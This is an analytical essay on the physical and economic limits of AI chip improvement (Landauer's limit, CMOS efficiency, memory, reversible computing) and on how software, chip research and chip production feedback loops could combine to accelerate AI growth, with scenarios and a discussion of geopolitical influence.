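A 100-megawatt data center can power 40,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. Suppose a new chip gives four times the compute per dollar but only twice the operations per joule. The site could power only half the new chips that the same budget would buy, so the AI population would double rather than quadruple unless the owner found another 100 megawatts.

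### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for every bit of information it erases:

**minimum energy per erased bit = kT ln 2**

k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, comes from the two values a bit can have. At room temperature (300 kelvins), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

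Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) uses addition to illustrate why erasing information produces heat. A computer that adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the 4 has lost some information, since the inputs could also have been 1 and 3. The lost information ends up in the disordered motion of electrons, which is heat. Cooling the chip lowers the minimum energy needed to erase information, but even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the cooling saves.

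Forethought converts the limit on erasing bits into a limit on arithmetic by considering an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one. This operation has to erase at least 8 bits, and Forethought allows 10 to cover intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin support the figure for current chips, since they imply that a 100-megawatt site does about 7 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule at peak.

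Forethought's allowance of 10 erasures is optimistic for any circuit that resembles today's. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that even a 4-bit operation switches at least 30 transistors. Each transistor also needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to keep random thermal motion from flipping its value. Thirty switches would therefore use 300 to 3,000 times the minimum, compared with Forethought's 10 times. If chips kept losing that energy at every switch, Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude would shrink to about 4 to 5, or 13–17 doublings.

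Some published comparisons with Landauer's limit suggest far more room than this. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy a modern logic gate uses per switch at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the limit, but describes AI hardware overall as 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than the limit. The larger figure includes the trillion or so operations behind each token, which better software might remove but better chips cannot.

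### What present silicon can still do

Forethought's estimate of two orders of magnitude comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, who studied CMOS, the standard way of building digital circuits from silicon transistors. They split the energy an operation uses into two main parts: switching the transistors and charging the wires between them.

The transistors' minimum energy use can be estimated by multiplying the lowest plausible energy per switch by the number of switches. The wires' energy use depends on their number, length and capacitance (how much charge they take up at a given voltage), and on the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, and halving the voltage saves three quarters of the energy. But a wire's capacitance per centimetre has barely changed since 2007, and voltage is hard to lower much further. Chips run at about 0.7 volts, and below roughly 0.2 volts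 they tend to lose more energy through leaking current than they save.

Ho and colleagues gave each of these quantities a range and sampled combinations at random. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The size of a multiplication circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. An H100 does 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, or 7.7 doublings. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

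Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the recent pace. At 40% a year, a 207-fold improvement would take about 16 years from the H100's release in 2022.

Rubin has used up less of that room than its headline speed suggests. Across a whole data center, it does about 1.6 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, slightly more than the H100, though the true gain is larger because the H100 figure leaves out cooling, networking and everything else around the chip. Rubin does almost nine times as many operations per joule at 4 bits. Much of the recent progress has therefore come from smaller number formats, which can't continue for long because engineers can halve four bits only twice more. In 4-bit operations per joule, Rubin is still about 340 times below Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit.

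*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is less hopeful. It describes the efficiency trend as flattening and gives a typical floor for CMOS of around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. Rubin's 16-bit operations use about 600 femtojoules, so only a sixfold improvement would remain. But Rubin's 4-bit operations already use about 70 femtojoules, which is below that floor, so a single floor can't be right for all number formats. This is a reason to prefer the estimate that Ho and colleagues built up from the parts of a circuit.

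The 207-fold figure applies to one kind of chip. It excludes optical connections, carbon nanotube wires, chips that calculate inside their memory, and designs that recover the energy stored in their transistors. Companies could adopt some of these one at a time, so there may be no clear point when a new technology replaces the current one.

### Memory, stacking and specialised chips

The 207-fold figure is also optimistic because it counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, while AI chips use a lot of energy fetching data from elsewhere. By Ho and colleagues' figures, reading one bit from DRAM, the main memory, takes about 33 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts a DRAM access at roughly 100 times the energy of an on-chip memory access. If a chip used half its energy for calculation and half for moving data,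 making the calculation 100 times as efficient would not quite double its operations per joule.

Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares NVIDIA GPUs from 2012 and 2022. The GPUs' speed at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The price per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks of memory chips are harder to make and package. DRAM chips used to quadruple in capacity every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling will take more than ten.

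Ma and Patterson propose several ways around the problem. One is to stack the processor and memory, which shortens the path between them. Putting the processor in the bottom layer of a memory stack would use a half to two thirds less power without slowing the memory down. A stack is harder to cool because it has less surface area, so the processor may have to run slowly. This is acceptable for generating text, because the processor would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data.

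Another option is to stack flash memory, the kind used in phones, to get ten times the capacity. Flash wears out when rewritten and is slow to start reading, so it suits a model's fixed weights better than an agent's constantly changing record of its work. Cerebras and Groq tried the opposite approach, with chips that relied entirely on fast on-chip memory, but language models became too large for it and both companies had to add DRAM.

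Specialised chips could save energy by leaving out circuits a particular job does not need. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can do per clock cycle, whereas a bare multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times the minimum. Some of the excess is control circuitry that any usable chip needs. Designers could remove part of the rest, but this would be a one-time saving, and the chip would be good at fewer things.

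Better memory could also raise utilisation. At the 10% assumed earlier, full use of the same chip would give ten times as much work, or 3.3 doublings. NVIDIA projects that Rubin systems will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation on one large model. That is a best case, but it far exceeds the usual gain from manufacturing improvements. TSMC, for example, expects its A14 process, due in 2028, to use up to 30% less power than its 2-nanometre process at the same speed.

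### Why compute per dollar could stop sooner

Prices have no equivalent of kT ln 2, so the limit on compute per dollar is much harder to estimate. Smaller transistors are cheaper only if the number that fit on a wafer rises faster than the wafer's price. A14 will fit over 20% more logic into the same area as the 2-nanometre process, but if an A14 wafer costs 20% more, almost the whole saving disappears. A13, planned for the following year, shrinks a chip by a further 6%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum*. A rise of about 6% in the wafer price would cancel that saving.

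TSMC is avoiding ASML's most advanced lithography machines for now because they are too expensive, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Maps Out A13 “1.3nm” & A12 “1.2nm” Nodes For 2029* (2026). Cost could therefore slow chip progress while physics still allows much smaller transistors.

A chip may also be faster because it contains more silicon. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, compared with 80 billion in the H100. That 4.2-fold increase is about two doublings, one of which comes from joining two full-size pieces of silicon instead of using one. This takes twice the wafer area, so it does little for compute per dollar.

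Electricity has been a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues give the example of an H100 that cost $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If it had used no electricity, the total cost would have fallen by only 9%. If the chip had been free, a dollar would have bought 11 times as much computing. A free chip with the full 207-fold gain in energy efficiency would have raised that to about 2,300 times, the most possible with present silicon at that electricity price.

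Much of the $30,000 was profit. If NVIDIA had sold everything at cost in its 2026 fiscal year, its customers would have got about 2.5 times as much compute for their money, or 1.3 doublings. Competition could deliver part of this one-time gain.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. Landauer considered this but thought the records of every step would soon fill the memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer could run the calculation forwards, copy the answer, then run the calculation backwards to clear the records without erasing information. This takes twice as long, though Bennett later showed that a little extra memory can reduce the delay.

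A practical reversible chip also has to recover the energy it uses to switch its circuits. Ordinary chips change voltages abruptly and lose that energy as heat. A reversible chip changes them gradually, so some of the energy flows back into the power supply and can be reused.

The saving depends on running the chip slowly. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the startup Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the chip's speed cuts its power to a quarter. Two half-speed chips then do the same work as one full-speed chip using half the electricity. By the same rule, a 100-fold gain in energy efficiency would require 100 times as many chips.

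At recent prices, running reversible chips more slowly to save electricity would cost more than it saved. With the H100's costs, doubling the number of chips would add $30,000 to save $1,500 of electricity, and would halve the compute per dollar spent on chips. Slowing down pays for itself only if electricity costs at least twice as much as the chips, or if a company can't get more power at any price. Reversible computing might therefore need very cheap chips before it could enlarge the AI population. Cooler chips can sit closer together, which would save some space and wiring.

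Vaire's test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy. In August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That is an advance for the field, but only about half a doubling of energy efficiency. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that the technology will take a long time to become mainstream.

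### From acceleration to an S-curve

With β = 0.2, λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes two years, the growth equation gives 6.6 doublings in about 4.6 years. The last of them takes about a month, less time than a factory needs to process a wafer. If 20 doublings were possible, the remaining 13 would take another six weeks.

The table compares this with a version in which every doubling takes at least nine months, the upper end of the earlier estimate for the shortest design and manufacturing cycle. It assumes that each new generation replaces all the old chips.

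| Returns to research | Shortest possible doubling | Time for 6.6 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 5 | No minimum | 4.6 years | 4.7 years |
| r = 5 | 9 months | 6.6 years | 17 years |
| r = 2 | No minimum | 6.1 years | 6.8 years |
| r = 2 | 9 months | 7.1 years | 17 years |

After accounting for manufacturing time, six orders of magnitude of remaining chip improvement would allow about ten more years of rapid progress than two would. The value of r hardly affects the result, because research soon stops being the slowest step.

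These calculations still let chips improve at full speed until they suddenly hit a wall. Real improvements should become harder to find as chips approach the limit. Ord suggests borrowing from the logistic equation, which adds a braking term to exponential growth. The chip equation then becomes:

**growth rate of H = δ · L^λ · H^(−β) · (1 − H/M)**

M is the highest hardware quality that the technology allows. When H is far below M, the last factor is close to 1 and changes almost nothing. As H approaches M, it falls to zero. The difficulty exponent is no longer constant but rises from about β to β + H/(M − H), and r falls accordingly. If today's chips have H = 1, the limit is 100 and β is 0.2, r changes as follows:

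| Hardware quality | r |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 1.9 |
| 44 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 0.1 |

Growth accelerates until chips are about 44 times better than today's and slows after that. Hardware quality therefore follows an S-curve over time, eventually levelling off. If β started at 0.5, so that r was about 2, growth would stop accelerating at 33 times today's quality.

The formula probably puts the slowdown too late because it treats the limit as a single barrier, when voltage, wires, memory and wafer prices can each slow progress at a different time. Historical r fell from 7.1 to 4.3 after 2008, while silicon was still far from its limit. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a summary of Ho and colleagues' paper, warns that returns to hardware research within CMOS "may rapidly diminish" if the limits are close. Measuring r = 5 today is therefore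 weak evidence that r will still be above 1 several doublings from now.

### Whether a new technology would reopen the loop

Pessimists expect the loop to end early because transistors can't shrink much further. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that transistor size and the number of computing cores explained almost all of their progress. The model predicted that GPU progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, assuming that transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of one silicon atom. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* also attributes GPU progress to smaller transistors and more cores, and points to the physical limits on shrinking.

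If compute per dollar could double only three more times, a fixed budget would eventually support eight times as many AIs, and the feedback loop would end within about four years.

The argument is strong for transistors but weaker for complete AI systems, whose recent gains have also come from smaller number formats, better memory and specialised circuits. These improvements have limits too, but because of them, progress seems unlikely to end as early as 2027. Even the nearby limit leaves room for a large increase in AI labour. If compute per dollar and operations per joule both rose 100-fold, the money and electricity that now support chips doing the work of 30–300 million people could support the work of 3–30 billion.

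Optimists expect a new technology to start another S-curve, as integrated circuits once did. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, the energy needed for one operation has fallen by more than 12 orders of magnitude since the 1940s, and no single technology provided all of that. The US Department of Energy has set a target of another thousandfold gain in energy efficiency over two decades, according to SLAC's *EES2 Pledge Signing Ceremony Program* (2025). Meeting that target would take improvement of 41% a year, almost exactly the recent pace, but a thousandfold gain is about five times Ho and colleagues' central estimate of what is still possible with present silicon.

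A replacement for silicon would have to compete with silicon chips that are still improving. If silicon ends up 100 times better than it is now, a new kind of chip that is ten times better than today's will still be ten times worse than its competition. Companies would have little reason to build factories for it until it caught up, and without factories it would miss many of the improvements that come from large-scale production.

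AI could make the transition from silicon easier. By the time silicon levelled off, the AI population would be near its largest, and AI researchers could turn to new materials and devices, where easy improvements might be plentiful again. But this work would need laboratory experiments and new equipment, the parts of chip research that AI speeds up least. Physics allows the step from two orders of magnitude of improvement to six, but the loop has no known route there until someone demonstrates a successor that is better than mature silicon and can be made cheaply.

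## Chip research combined with better software and more factories

Even if silicon levelled off and nothing replaced it, the AI population could keep growing, because it depends on three quantities multiplied together:

**AI instances = chips in use × compute per chip × instances per unit of compute**

More factories produce more chips, chip research makes each chip better, and better software lets the same compute run more AI instances. The table compares the feedback loops behind these three kinds of growth. The probabilities, the room for improvement and the order come from Forethought, while the returns and delays for chip technology are based on evidence about past chip research and NVIDIA's Vera Rubin.

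| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returns to research or investment (r) | About 1.2, range 0.4–3.6 | About 2–5 | About 1 or more |
| Delay before AI benefits | Days to about 3 months | Over a year from finished design | Years |
| Room for improvement | 12 orders of magnitude | 6, of which 2 with present silicon | 5 on Earth |
| Chance of accelerating alone | 50% | 65% | 80% |
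| Likely order of automation | First | Second | Last |

How much software can improve is especially uncertain. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then cut training compute by five orders of magnitude. Another seven might be possible, but that figure is close to guesswork. The estimate covers only training efficiency, so much of the gain would probably produce smarter models rather than more copies.

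Energy is the limit on chip production. Forethought estimates that production could grow by five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and capturing everything the sun emits would add nine more. If chips that now do the work of 30–300 million people became 100,000 times as numerous, they could do the work of 3–30 trillion.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can observe their own employees doing it. Chip research involves more varied tasks, and much of the expertise passes from one specialist to another inside companies that do not build AI models. The AI's work is also harder to check when that requires a physical experiment. Chip production comes last because it needs capable robots.

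So far, AI has automated more of AI research than of chip research. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as evidence that AI research could soon be mostly automated. No chip company has published comparable figures.

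### How likely each loop is to accelerate

Forethought gives about a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would produce accelerating growth, and about 90% for all three loops together. These figures, like the 50%, 65% and 80% for the separate loops, are rough judgements. They exclude the effects of regulation and conflict, so they are too high as overall forecasts.

Leaving out conflict probably overstates the hardware loops more than the software loop. A war over Taiwan could stop most of the world's production of advanced chips, while software researchers elsewhere could continue working with the chips they already had.

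The 80% for chip production is based on the argument that once robots can do all the work of building robots and chip factories, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more. That gives an r of 1, or steady exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, although Forethought points out that innovation has historically more than made up for such shortages.

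The combined probabilities are lower than they would be if the loops were independent. Independent chances of 50% and 65% would give an 82.5% chance that at least one of software and chip technology accelerated by itself, even before counting any help they gave each other. Forethought gives a lower figure, 75%, because it expects the loops to succeed or fail together. All three loops are weak if greater intelligence does little for research, and both hardware loops are weak if extra compute does little for intelligence. Very fast acceleration and no acceleration are therefore both more likely than the separate estimates suggest.

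### Why the returns add up

Two loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate together if they enlarge the same AI workforce. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chips. Each time the total research ever done doubles, software becomes 2^0.7, or 1.62, times as efficient, and chips become 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as good. An AI company with both improvements can run 1.62 × 1.52 = 2.46 times as many AI researchers.

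The workforce only has to double in that time to keep the growth rate constant. Software alone and chips alone both fall short of this, but the combination exceeds it. In the table, the parallel-work exponent λ is 1 and there are no delays.

| What AI improves | Growth in the workforce when total research doubles | Time for the next doubling of research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software only | 1.62-fold | 23% longer than the last |
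| Chips only | 1.52-fold | 32% longer |
| Both | 2.46-fold | 19% shorter |

Multiplying the two gains adds their exponents, so the combined r is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. The growth model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues adds the loops in the same way, after weighting each loop by the share of its research that AI does.

Growth still accelerates even though an AI instance cannot work on software and chips at the same time. If half of the instances work on each, both fields start with fewer researchers and progress more slowly at first, but each field's workforce still doubles whenever the total workforce does.

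Delays matter more. If better chips take a year to arrive, the AI population will at first follow the "software only" row, and its growth will slow down until the chips are in use, then speed up again. An observer could easily mistake the slowdown for a failure of the feedback.

If r for chips is 2 or more, chip research can accelerate without better software, but better software would still make it much faster. With r at 2 for chips alone, each doubling of total research takes half as long as the one before. With software added at an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 31% as long as the one before.

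### The case for expecting software to lead

Chip research has the stronger measured returns, but software research produces gains sooner. This is one of the main reasons Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, concentrate on software. They argue that better hardware typically has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. That is a little too pessimistic for a new chip design that uses an existing manufacturing process, since Vera Rubin took about 14 months from tape-out to useful work.

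In Chan and colleagues' model, software can improve a lot even in the 14 months between a chip's tape-out and its first use. They use the same growth equation for software as for chips, with values averaged over three areas of AI research: λ is 1.40 and the difficulty exponent β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If AI took over all software research on the day a new chip was taped out, software efficiency would double five times before the chip was in use. The AI workforce could by then be 32 times as large without any new chips.

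Those speeds are probably too high. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe when teams duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that compute grew alongside software in the historical data, so some of the progress credited to software may have depended on compute. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, software progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17, but software would still be well ahead of chips.

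Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the world's best at the time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold per year, or 2.6 doublings of efficiency. Compute per dollar doubles only 0.4–0.6 times per year.

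Some software gains do not require training a new model from scratch. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* describes three versions of Claude Sonnet that predicted text almost equally well after their initial training. They still scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because the company had improved the later stage of training, in which a model learns by attempting tasks.

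IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said progress may keep speeding up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger. He also said that compute remains an important foundation for AI research.

### If software gains run out

The compute used to train a model doesn't include the compute used for the many experiments that led to it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Better algorithms may have produced most of the recent progress only because researchers had so much more compute to find them with. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

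Estimates differ on how much of Anthropic's recent speed-up came from AI. METR examined the company's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's share falls below 50% after allowing for the extra compute that the company probably gave its researchers.

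Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

**speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45**

If better software let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, progress would be only 46% faster, because the researchers would have to share the same compute for experiments. With chips that were twice as good, the company could run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many researchers, so progress would be twice as fast. The exponents behind these estimates are debatable, but better chips would still help more because they also add compute for experiments.

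Better algorithms can also help by reducing the compute that experiments need. But if researchers can learn what works in the largest models only by running experiments that grow with those models, more efficient algorithms do not remove the compute shortage. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether experiments must grow this way. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out an explosion from software alone. The model assumes this strong dependence on compute, so it shows what would follow from the dependence but does not establish that it exists.

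Some algorithms also work better as training runs grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a company that triples its training compute and measures an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold from a year's improvements in algorithms. Tested with the previous year's compute, the same algorithms give only a 2.5-fold gain. The smaller figure applies to a software loop with a fixed stock of chips.

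Davidson expects the effect to be small in reality. But in the example, the correction lowers r by about a quarter, which would take an r of 1.2 down to 0.9. Software returns are close enough to the threshold that a modest measurement error can change the conclusion. Returns to chip research are further above it, at least while chips are far from their physical limits.

The software loop may not have passed the threshold yet. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration sustains itself only if each additional point on an index of AI capabilities raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. They think this figure has been rising, so the estimate does not rule out an explosion later.

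Software progress could also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, engineers can at most double its speed. AI might quickly exhaust these easily tested improvements while making slower progress on new model designs. The loop would then look strong for a while but stall well short of 12 orders of magnitude.

Chip research would matter most after such a stall. The AI workforce would be much larger by then, and engineers who had been working on software could move to chips. Any improvement they made to chips would also multiply the earlier software gains, because every chip would run the more efficient software.

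### Gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios

Forethought describes three ways the loops could combine, and considers all of them fairly plausible.

In the *gradual* scenario, software and chip research can't make growth accelerate, even together. Growth accelerates only once robots can also build chip factories. It starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024 and eventually reaches doubling times of months or less. The AI population would at first grow mainly because there were more chips, and people would have years of warning. This scenario requires r for chips to be below 1, well under its historical value. That could happen if silicon is close to its limits or if AI is poor at improving manufacturing.

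The *bumpy* scenario starts with a rapid software explosion that slows after about three orders of magnitude of improvement. If companies used the whole gain to run more copies of the same model, the AI population would grow about 1,000-fold on existing chips. They would probably use part of the gain for smarter models. Growth would then slow until better hardware arrived. The later explosion in chips and factories would begin slowly before becoming extremely fast.

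The length of the pause would depend largely on chip research. With a chip cycle of at least six to nine months, and new chips only a small part of the stock at first, the AI population might level off for a year or more before growing again.

In the *rapid* scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, enough to run a million times as many copies of the original model, or fewer copies of much better ones. These AIs invent ways to make chips and build factories much faster, so the hardware loops take over from software progress before it has noticeably slowed.

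The handover is the least convincing part of this story, because companies would have to use existing factories to build the first equipment for any faster method. Some pause seems likely even after a very large software explosion, unless the AIs could improve chip designs enough to keep progress going in the meantime.

Forethought says strategists have paid little attention to the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion. The bumpy scenario especially deserves more attention, because it fits both the short delays in software and the higher measured returns in chips.

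### Who would hold influence

A software explosion would give most of the power to whoever owned the most chips and the best algorithms. Forethought expects this to happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute and leading developers. If the explosion were large enough, a single company could pull far ahead of everyone else.

Chip research would spread influence more widely, because it depends on firms in several countries. The United States has NVIDIA and the main suppliers of design software, Taiwan has TSMC, South Korea has Samsung and SK Hynix, and the Netherlands has ASML. Forethought also includes Japan, which has a large share of the semiconductor industry. Most of these firms would not control the AI workforce, but AI companies would need their factories, machines and confidential records to improve chips.

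The firms could use that position to raise prices, choose their customers or demand access to the best AI systems. Governments could do the same through export controls. AI companies can reduce their dependence on some suppliers, as OpenAI did with NVIDIA by developing the Jalapeño chip with Broadcom. Replacing TSMC or ASML would be far harder, and a country would need many years to build the whole supply chain itself, even with help from AI.

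This influence works slowly. If ASML stopped selling lithography machines, factories could still make chips with the machines they had, and existing AI instances would keep running. ASML could limit how much the AI population grew over the following years but could do little about a software explosion that lasted six months. Chip firms would have the most influence during the pause in the bumpy scenario, when AI companies had used up the quick software gains and needed better hardware to go further.

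If growth came to depend on building more factories, mines and power plants, influence would spread further. Forethought thinks China and the Gulf states would be more likely to play a large part, because they can expand industry quickly and have more permissive regulations. A country that was behind in both AI software and chip design could catch up by building faster. But if a software explosion had given the leading country a decisive military advantage, which Chan and colleagues consider possible, other countries might never be able to catch up.
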